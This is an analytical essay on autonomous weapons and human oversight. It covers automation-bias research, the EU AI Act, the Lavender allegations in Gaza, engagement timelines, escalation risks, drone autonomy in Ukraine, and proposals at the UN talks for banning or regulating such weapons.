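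The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado in 2003 thought that the jet's IFF equipment had probably failed in flight without warning the crew. Had the MAA existed then, it could have required a cockpit warning for that fault. It could not have changed the criteria by which the American Patriot battery took the jet for a missile. Even a British battery would have fallen outside the MAA's certification of aircraft.

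Britain could close part of this gap by making duty holders answerable for the risk that their weapons pose to friendly forces through misidentification. The MAA's existing methods would suit this fairly well, because the victims would be the ministry's own people, whose deaths it would know about. Extending the duty to foreign civilians would be a much larger step. A duty holder has to stop flying when the risk to life is too high, but the same officer would be under orders to keep attacking. Commanders also already weigh civilian harm against military advantage under a different body of law.

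## Does legally required human oversight stay real?

Cockpit certification requires trials with real crews, which are expensive. For software that helps officials make decisions, many governments have chosen the cheaper safeguard of requiring a person to review its proposals. Courts, police forces and welfare offices have worked under such rules for years, and their experience is a warning to anyone who wants a similar rule for weapons. Reviewers often approve the software's mistakes, and when they overrule it, they are often wrong to. Some methods do help people catch more errors, though, and a law could require evidence that a crew actually catches them.

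### What 41 policies ask of people

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can get around these restrictions by having an official sign each decision. Another 14 stress that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines it precisely, but they broadly expect reviewers to have the authority to disagree, to understand how the algorithm works and to weigh all the relevant information.

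Green then compared these demands with research on how people use algorithms. London police officers who checked the matches proposed by a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were. American judges tend to make the opposite error, frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In the studies Green cites, explaining the algorithm's output to reviewers, a popular remedy, did not help them use the predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more.

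Some evidence suggests that human oversight can work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm estimates how likely the authorities are to later remove a child from home, and child welfare staff use the estimate to decide which families to investigate. One evaluation found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

Green's survey is about government offices, but an army can measure its missile crews' mistakes more easily than a court system can measure its judges'. Nobody can find out whether a defendant kept in jail would have committed a crime if released, but someone usually knows by the next morning whether a radar track was a friendly jet. This advantage largely disappears when the question is whether a particular man belongs to an armed group.

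### How a check becomes a formality

Nominal oversight is human review that exists on paper but rarely changes what the machine does. Automation bias is one cause, and it can occur without time pressure. Kahn and colleagues describe a British case in which the Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches, because its accounting software showed that money was missing. There was substantial evidence that the software was faulty, but the people relying on it found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch operators were stealing.

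Lost skill is another cause. An army usually buys classification software because it outperforms people, then relies on those people to catch its mistakes. Green points out that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Operators also get out of practice when they stop identifying aircraft themselves.

A reviewer also needs something to compare the software's answer with. If her screen shows only "missile, 94%", she can only agree or guess. Even with full information, a quota can make the check pointless. Suppose a headquarters expects its analysts to approve 50 targets a day and the software proposes 55. The analysts can reject only five without missing the quota, however many of the proposals are wrong.

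Finally, an operator may fear being blamed for overriding a machine that turns out to be right. Let $p$ be the chance, as she sees it, that the machine is wrong. Let $B_o$ be the blame for wrongly overriding it and $B_f$ the blame for wrongly following it. If she only wants to protect herself, she will override it when $p\,B_f$ is greater than $(1-p)\,B_o$, which means when:

$$p > \frac{B_o}{B_o + B_f}$$

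If an operator's superiors punish a wrong override four times as severely as a wrong approval, she has to be more than 80% sure that the machine is wrong before she overrides it. Such an imbalance is easy to imagine in an air-defence battery. If she ignores a real missile, people on her own side die and everyone asks why she didn't believe the screen, whereas if she shoots at a false one, she can say that she was relying on the screen.

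She can also be blamed when she follows the machine. Detroit police once arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators, although the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green objects that a rule requiring human review gives leaders someone to blame for a system they chose.

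### Do soldiers trust the machine too much?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to advice in a military task. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers they received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers after seeing it.

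Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model predicts that people with the least background in AI would switch their answer after advice from an AI 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. They attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. If that is right, a one-day introduction to AI could make operators trust it more without making them better at spotting errors.

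But switching wasn't always a mistake, because half the advice was correct. The participants were also bad at telling the aircraft apart. In practice they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to almost any adviser.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, civilians aged 25 or under with some university education. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.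 The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been tested, and switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested one.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training made the difference but say they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, attend a selective academy and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar. None had served as an officer, and no lives depended on their answers.

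The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. If this is literally true, people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations, because the advice was correct in only about half of the trials. More probably, the figure includes many trials in which people kept their answer because the advice agreed with it.

An army would also not field an AI that is wrong half the time. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Operators who had watched a reliable system for months might therefore accept more than 8% of its rare mistakes.

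The West Point paper also mentions a finding that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A hesitant operator could therefore be a fairly good safeguard in semi-automatic mode but a poor one in automatic mode, where doing nothing lets the weapon shoot.

### A law that names automation bias

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *Article 14*, which the European Commission's page gives as it stood in July 2026, requires that people be able to "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems, with suitable interface tools. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of this bias.

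Awareness is a modest requirement, because a maker could arguably meet it with a page in the manual or a warning on the screen, and people can know about a bias without resisting it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also argue that the law divides responsibility between a system's makers and users in a way that doesn't match the causes of the bias. For example, a confusing display and an overworked reviewer may together cause an error that neither would cause alone, but the maker controls only the display and the employer only the workload.

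A more concrete clause requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. This can catch errors, but it does little if both people look at the same misleading picture or the second knows what the first decided. The law also allows exceptions for police, border control and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can take away someone's freedom.

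None of this binds weapons makers, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An amendment in July 2026 also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Article 14 could still be a model for wording a weapons rule, but there is no record yet of how well it works.

### Twenty seconds per target?

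The best-known allegation of nominal oversight in war concerns Lavender, a tool that the Israeli army has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call reported that Lavender marked people as suspected militants for the army to attack. According to Utrecht University's summary, the report drew on six intelligence officers, who said that the tool had identified 37,000 potential targets at its peak. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

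The sources also claimed that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their account. If both claims are true, the check would have missed nearly all the errors, because a man the software wrongly marked would pass it.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called the tool "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. A few days after the report, UPI (2024) quoted an IDF spokesman defending the tool's use.

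The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that in both, a machine looks at the data first and a person comes in afterwards. They disagree about what that person did. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't settle the matter unless the army gives full access to its systems. A record of how long analysts had each file open, and what they looked at, would answer much of the question.

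Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. If so, the problem would lie with commanders, and a better screen for the analyst can't correct a commander's decision to accept weak evidence. A careful analyst also can't do much if the data are bad. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

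On either account, Lavender is decision support and not an autonomous weapon, because people decided on the attacks. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave such tools in use, and they are spreading because they save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven, an American targeting system, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The cut in staff may be harmless if the software took over the searching and the checking stayed as thorough as before, but the staff numbers don't show whether that happened.

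### What helps people catch the machine's errors?

One promising method is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. In one of them, Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs on 199 participants, which slowed people down by making them give their own answer first, ask for the AI's advice, or wait for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, which suggests that crews would complain about them and commanders might switch them off.

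On a missile console, the software could hide the missile symbol until the operator had classified the track from its speed, height and course. This would take seconds that she may not have in combat. It would be much better suited to a targeting cell that plans attacks hours ahead.

The aircraft experiments already had this safeguard, since everyone answered before seeing the advice. The cadets' 8% might therefore be higher on a console that shows the machine's answer from the start.

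Displays can also help if they lead the operator to check for herself. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs encourage users to think critically and verify independently, while simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. For an air-defence crew, a plot of the track's actual height over the last minute would probably be more useful than a sentence on why the software classified it as a missile.

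Training has a mixed record of reducing automation bias. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training, and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The cadets' results suggest that a long military education with some teaching about AI may work better, but giving every drone operator that education would take years.

### Requiring proof instead of a person

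Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they use an algorithm. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. Agencies would test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public, who are easier to recruit, and then with the officials who will do the job. An agency could go ahead only if the tests showed better decisions. It would also have to publish its case, win approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring the system in use. For a weapon, a parliamentary committee with security clearance could review the results, though this would provide less scrutiny than publishing them.

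How often reviewers override an algorithm doesn't show whether they catch its errors. Guidance on the EU's data protection law warns that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions may count as automated, which gives agencies a reason to aim for a certain number of overrides. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a crew has to reject 10%. A good crew might reject exactly the 100 wrong ones. A crew that rejects 100 at random would have the same override rate but catch only about ten of the wrong ones, so about 90 wrong attacks would go ahead.

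A better test would plant wrong targets among the right ones and count how many of each the crew rejects. To show with 95% confidence that a crew misses fewer than one wrong target in 20, testers would need to plant at least 59, and the crew would have to reject them all. A crew that misses one in 20 would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 59, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$.

Crews may also become less careful after the trial. Airports deal with this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. A drone console could similarly show false requests to fire, as long as the software reliably blocked any attack the operator approved in response. This would be riskier for a missile battery, because an operator who suspects a test may hesitate over a real missile.

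Green's evidence weakens the case for any treaty that only requires a human to approve each attack, because a state could comply with approvals as quick as those alleged in Gaza. It counts much less against a rule that sets a pass mark for catching errors. Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before use, so his survey can't show that such a rule would fail. Directive 3000.09 comes closer to such a rule than those policies do, since it requires demonstrations that people can exercise judgment, but it sets no pass mark.

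Tests might also show that the reviewer makes things worse, as some American judges seem to. A rule meant only to reduce errors would then favour removing the reviewer, as Heller expects for many weapons. Green would accept removing the reviewer where the algorithm has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. That might include intercepting an artillery shell, but it would not include deciding whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a guard or a farmer.

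Green would also have governments prohibit some uses outright because they violate basic rights, however accurate the algorithm or careful the reviewer. The tests would apply only to the uses that remain. His examples of uses to prohibit are facial recognition and predictive policing, but people who want to ban weapons that target humans make the same kind of argument.

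## Can good design withstand the speed of combat?

A crew that catches planted errors in a trial may miss real ones if its commander later gives it twice as many targets and half the time. This is the best argument that supporters of a ban have against design standards. Armies gain an advantage by deciding faster, running more weapons per person and continuing to attack without a radio link. They will therefore soon use any time that a better console saves to take on more targets or cut crews, and the overload will bring the errors back. Sometimes the fix itself causes trouble, as when Army units put Patriot's launchers on standby after one shootdown and so created the conditions for the next.

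Competition makes it hard for one state to hold back. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but that it might have to respond to a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban, quote him in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). But they also say that armies have a reason to keep people involved, because they fear that fast weapons will destroy their own side.

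### How much time does a crew have?

Suppose a missile flies towards a warship five metres above the sea. The ship's radar, 20 metres up, can't see it until it comes over the horizon. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, and allowing for the slight bending of radar beams in the air, the radar first sees it at:

$$d \approx 4.12\,(\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{5}) \approx 28 \text{ km}$$

At 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 92 seconds later. At 850 metres per second it takes about 33 seconds.

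The crew can't use all of that time. Assume the radar needs eight seconds to establish a steady track and the launcher needs two seconds to fire after the order. The interceptor averages 900 metres per second and has to hit the missile at least three kilometres from the ship. If the crew wants time for a second shot, it also needs three seconds to see that the first one missed. These are round numbers for illustration, not the specifications of a real system.

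| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first sight to impact | 92 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Left for the decision, with one shot | 69 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Left for the decision, with time for a second shot | 58 seconds | None |

The crew could make a 45-second check like the one imagined for the drone operator against the slower missile. With the faster one, an operator has time to read one or two facts but not to investigate. If she also wants time for a second shot in case the first misses, she has to order the first before the radar has a steady track. She could fire two interceptors at once instead, but the ship would run out of them sooner.

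Some interface improvements, such as a permanent display of the engagement mode and a warning that the IFF equipment has failed, help at either speed because the crew can use them before the attack starts. A plot of the track's height and speed takes only a few seconds to read, so it could still help in the 16-second case if it appears next to the missile symbol rather than in a menu. Hiding the software's classification until the operator has made her own and radioing another ship are practical only against the slower missile. Where no time remains, the useful design work is in setting up automatic mode beforehand, for example by marking sectors where the weapon must not fire.

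A crew usually has much more time to identify a friendly jet than a sea-skimming missile. A powerful enough radar could detect a jet flying at 3,000 metres from about 240 kilometres away, or 16 minutes before it arrived at 250 metres per second. The crew starts to hurry when somebody, or the software, labels the jet a missile. A screen that showed "tracked for 11 minutes" would help them notice the error, because a sea-skimming missile can't have been in view for more than a minute and a half.

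A navy can also give a crew more time with equipment other than the console. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the low missile 235 kilometres away, which would give the ship more than four and a half minutes' warning even at the higher speed. This requires keeping an aircraft in the air day and night, so the constraint is money rather than human ability.

### Can someone who only watches take over?

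An operator who has spent the night watching a machine can do less in sixteen seconds than one who has been doing the work herself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing mostly on industrial control rooms. Engineers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave him the parts they could not automate. He has to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual, but his skills have faded because he rarely uses them.

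An operator who has to act at once also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process and has to rely on the one he already has. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

Bainbridge argued that a person cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer weighs more facts, faster, than a person can. At best, the operator can judge whether the decisions look acceptable. She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An army that plants false targets on its drone consoles would therefore have to tell operators afterwards which ones were tests.

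Most of these problems can be reduced, but doing so is expensive. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them frequent practice on realistic simulators. She thought the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. After 1991 the US Army instead reduced training for Patriot crews. Nearly 30 years after Bainbridge's paper, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues were still looking for places where these problems persisted (*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, 2012).

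Her exception is a failure that unfolds within seconds and without warning. She wrote that only a reliable automatic response can deal with such a failure, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. This is close to a conditional argument for a ban. It applies better to some weapons than to others because they differ in whether they have a safe response. Many plants can safely shut down, and an attack drone can break off. A ship under attack has no such option, because shutting down its defences would let the missile hit.

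### Are some accidents inevitable?

Normal-accident theory, which Hawley and Ding apply to Patriot, comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. He thought accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and are so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells Perrow's main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Somebody had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Another valve then stuck open, and its light failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

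Air defences have both of Perrow's properties, and they also meet a great many aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If there were $N$ such encounters and each carried a chance $p$ of a wrongful shootdown, the chance of getting through the war without one was:

$$P = (1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

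With two million encounters and a one-in-a-million risk of a shootdown in each, the expected number of shootdowns is two, which is how many occurred. The chance of none is about 14%. To have a 90% chance of none, the Army would have needed a risk of about one in 19 million per encounter.

So Perrow is right that no effort brings the risk to zero. But halving $p$ halves the expected number of deaths, and Perrow wrote that trying harder to prevent failures "will help a great deal". His argument rules out a standard of zero accidents, but a standard could still require fewer, unless even one would be intolerable.

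The US Navy's submarine record is good evidence that rules can reduce accidents in a complex military system. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After losing the Thresher in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme covering design, materials, construction and testing. Over the next forty years it lost one more submarine, the Scorpion, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. Scharre doubts that armed forces in many countries could apply such rigour to all autonomous weapons. Those weapons would also face enemies who adapt, whereas SUBSAFE protects submarines against the sea, which does not.

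Scharre's own argument is about how much damage a weapon can do before somebody stops it. He compares weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has already chosen, while the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault caused both to misidentify civilian transmitters as targets, the Harpy would be more likely to come across one, but it could still destroy only one. An autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it had fired them all.

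Copies of the same software also fail together. Suppose 100 human operators each have an independent 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. On average, one of them will. If 100 drones share software with a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes them attack the wrong target, the average is also one, but there is a 99% chance that none of them will and a 1% chance that all 100 will. An army can survive scattered errors much more easily than 100 at once.

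This explains why autonomous weapons' rare errors could be much worse than people's, but it doesn't show that the weapons err more often. A better interface won't help when nobody can reach the weapon. Armies can limit the damage by giving the weapons fewer munitions and less time to search, and by running different software on different units, but all of these measures make the weapons less useful. Scharre concludes that the military need must be "quite high" to justify the risk, which falls short of a call for a ban.

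### When both sides automate

Altmann and Sauer are more worried about what happens when two automated forces meet. They imagine two drone swarms facing each other in a crisis, each programmed to respond to an attack within a fraction of a second. One side's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and fires, the other side's software fires back, and a war starts before anyone has decided to fight.

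The danger doesn't require reckless programming. Suppose one side's drones answer an attack with 1.5 times the force they received, and the other side's with 0.9 times. The second side could honestly call its rule restrained. But each full exchange multiplies the force by 1.35, so after ten exchanges it has grown to about 20 times its original level. If each exchange takes two seconds, this happens in 20 seconds.

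Something similar has already happened in markets. In 2011 the pricing software of two booksellers on Amazon drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. In May 2010 the main US share index lost nearly 10% within minutes, and automated trading at least made the fall worse. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but no comparable authority can suspend a war. During the Cold War, people acted as the check. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of five American missiles to be false because a real first strike would have been far larger. Altmann and Sauer point out that people had at least ten minutes to reconsider during false alarms of this kind.

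Nobody can test these interactions beforehand, because no army will share its software with an enemy. To that extent, no design standard for a console can prevent the errors. Either side could still break the loop by making its drones wait for a human, but it might lose them while they waited. States could also agree to keep swarms apart. Altmann and Sauer consider such an agreement but doubt that any state with these weapons would accept the loss of capability. They don't expect such a spiral against an enemy without autonomous weapons.

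The evidence for this danger still consists of analogies and scenarios. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, for example, Leys works through five imagined confrontations between the United States and an adversary. The stock market is also an imperfect analogy for combat, because armies can build in pauses that would cost a trader money.

### What jamming has changed in Ukraine

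In Ukraine the pressure to automate comes largely from jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot steered towards an old car and selected it, and a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. He let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. Its computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use this drone, and the company's head of testing said such drones are useful because they are hard to jam.

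Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, calls this kind of target lock very useful. According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, he said operators often lose the signal shortly before impact, either from jamming or because a steep dive breaks the satellite link. He added that every system now on the battlefield keeps a human largely in the loop. He and The Fourth Law both have reasons to stress this, but *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in a Norwegian technology magazine, also reports that people still fly the drones manually to the target. It adds that full autonomy may be possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

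A drone with target lock isn't an autonomous weapon if a human has selected the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. Another car may pull up beside the targeted one in that time, and the operator can't call the drone back if jamming has cut the link. But this is a far smaller risk than letting a drone search for targets for hours. Jamming is a strong reason to automate the final 18 seconds, but a much weaker reason to automate the choice of target.

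The pressure for autonomy extends beyond 500 metres. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies its target alone after losing contact. He warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Staffing is another motive. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, a representative of the manufacturer Frontline Robotics says autonomy lets one operator control more drones, which matters to a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy.

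Russia may have gone further. Katola (August 2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators had found a small Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition code in the wreckage. The code is good evidence that the drone could recognise objects, but weaker evidence that nobody had picked the target, because a drone with target lock also needs recognition software. To settle the question, investigators would need to know what orders the drone had at launch and whether it was in contact with an operator.

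LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop the development", 2026) discusses dummy targets as a defence against such drones. If jamming stops working, an enemy will try to fool the recognition software instead, and the drone's makers will have to repeat their tests during a war.

### Which attacks can wait?

The warship's 16 seconds are an extreme case. A commander who wants to destroy a bridge, a depot or a parked launcher usually has minutes or hours. Scharre considers the military value of fully autonomous weapons against people "questionable, at best", because soldiers on foot move so slowly that a defender loses little by asking a human to approve each shot. He also notes that jamming rarely blocks all communication. A drone that finds a radar could send a single picture over a short-range, jam-resistant link to a person in a nearby vehicle, although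 that person would have to work closer to the enemy.

Even some very fast engagements leave time for a person to approve the target. The US system C-RAM shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. Its software marks off the sky around friendly aircraft, and an operator confirms each target before the system fires. The operator's check may be brief because there is so little time, but the software has already protected the aircraft the operator is most likely to overlook. At least 30 countries have similar defences that can be set to fire without approval.

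Limits on area, duration and target type help where a weapon has to act alone. A munition that searches for 15 minutes instead of two and a half hours has about a tenth as much time to find a wrong target, but also a tenth as much time to find a right one, unless scouts already know roughly where the enemy is. Such limits therefore hamper a planned attack only a little but greatly hamper a search for hidden launchers, where a commander will be most tempted to waive them.

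States can also make the slower mode the default. A warship could stay in semi-automatic mode until several missiles appeared at once. A drone that lost its link could proceed only to targets that a human had already approved, a setting Scharre calls "fail-safe". Under his "fail-dangerous" option the drone may also defend itself, and under "fail-deadly" it may look for new targets. The choice is a software setting, so a military can easily adopt a safe default and later abandon it, as the US Army did with Patriot.

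### Would the same pressure break a ban?

If the pressures of war would lead states to break a rule on workload, they might lead states to break a ban too. Supporters of design standards can fairly raise this objection against anyone who relies on the tempo argument. It also applies to Altmann and Sauer, who reject a temporary halt to development partly because civilian technology would make it easy to break. A state could use the same technology to break the permanent ban they prefer. They reply that a ban might offer enough advantages for states to invest in detecting violations.

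A better answer from supporters of a ban is that a clear prohibition is harder to erode gradually. If a rule allows nine drones per operator, a commander short of staff can ask for ten, then twelve, and each step looks small. A rule that no machine may select a person as a target can't be loosened in such small steps. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about poison gas in the 1960s. He argued that enemies can observe "no gas" without negotiating, but with "some gas" they would have to settle how much, where and against whom.

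The Second World War offers a rough comparison between banning a weapon and restricting its use, because much the same states were bound by, or had at least signed, rules of both kinds. By 1936 the main naval powers had agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before putting its crew and passengers in a safe place. This restricted how navies used submarines without banning them, as a limit on engagement modes would for autonomous weapons. Germany abandoned the rule in stages. It allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios, then on ships sailing without lights, and by August 1940 on almost any ship in a wide zone around Britain. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

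The 1925 Geneva Protocol, by contrast, prohibited the use of poison gas in war. Britain, Germany and the United States all held large stocks, yet none of them used gas in battle against the others, even when they faced defeat or heavy losses. That fits Schelling's argument, but the two rules differed in more than clarity. A submarine that surfaced to rescue a crew gave up its main advantage, whereas gas offered little advantage against soldiers with masks and risked retaliation against cities. The United States hadn't even ratified the protocol. The ban failed where the victims could not retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China.

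A ban that seems clear can also leave room to dispute what it covers. In 1899 several states renounced projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and argued that cylinders were not projectiles.

Landmines are the most recent test of whether a ban can hold under pressure. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines held among its members for decades, although Russia, China and the United States never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia and felt threatened after it invaded Ukraine, left between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine could not lawfully leave during a war, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The ban failed under pressure in these states, but they had to act openly, with parliamentary debates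 and formal notices, whereas a commander can raise the number of drones per operator without either.

Altmann and Sauer cite the 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently as a precedent. States agreed on the ban before armies had adopted such weapons, and it has largely held. But it is a weak test of whether a ban can withstand wartime pressure, because an army that can shoot a soldier gains little from blinding him.

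These cases suggest that a ban survives when the weapon adds little military value or the enemy can retaliate. Clear wording seems to help, but not enough if states believe they need the weapon. Sauer (2021) argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh its military benefits. Governments are most likely to agree to ban weapons that hunt people, if Scharre is right that these have limited value, and least likely to agree to ban autonomous missile defence, where a crew may have no time to decide.

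Drones that keep attacking under jamming fall in between, and a ban on them could also be weakened gradually. An army might begin by letting a drone lock onto one chosen vehicle from 500 metres, then extend the range to five kilometres, then let the drone find the vehicle again after losing sight of it, and finally let it attack any vehicle of the same type nearby. At that last step the machine is selecting the target. Unless a treaty defines exactly where selection begins, a ban would be as easy to weaken as a limit on workload.

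## What have states proposed to ban and to regulate?

Most proposals at the UN talks follow the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, partly through rules on design and training. In November 2026 states agreed to spend two more years developing an international text, but they did not agree to make it legally binding.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) drafts the text. Both the group and the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a clause that all the others support.

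### Three proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, has asked states since 2021 to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed wording for the second prohibition, which would cover weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and weapons whose target profile represents people. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that leads the weapon to attack.

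The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a serious risk of unlawful killing. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender may look to a sensor much like one who is still fighting. The ICRC also warns that police might use these weapons, that armed groups might acquire them, and that they could be used for crime or terrorism.

It would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. A bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank's status is much less likely to change.

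The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, a member of the coalition, pointed out in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft then under discussion directed states to maintain human control but did not clearly prohibit weapons without it.

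The Stop Killer Robots campaign also supports design rules. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), it welcomed the draft's paragraph on interfaces, instructions and training, because it thinks nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without controlling it. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement from the same session, it asked states to turn the draft's measures on testing, training and bias into legal requirements.

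In 2023 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea proposed draft articles that also had two parts. One prohibited weapons that the law of war already forbids, such as those designed to attack civilians. The other listed measures for designing and using autonomous weapons lawfully, such as limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack.

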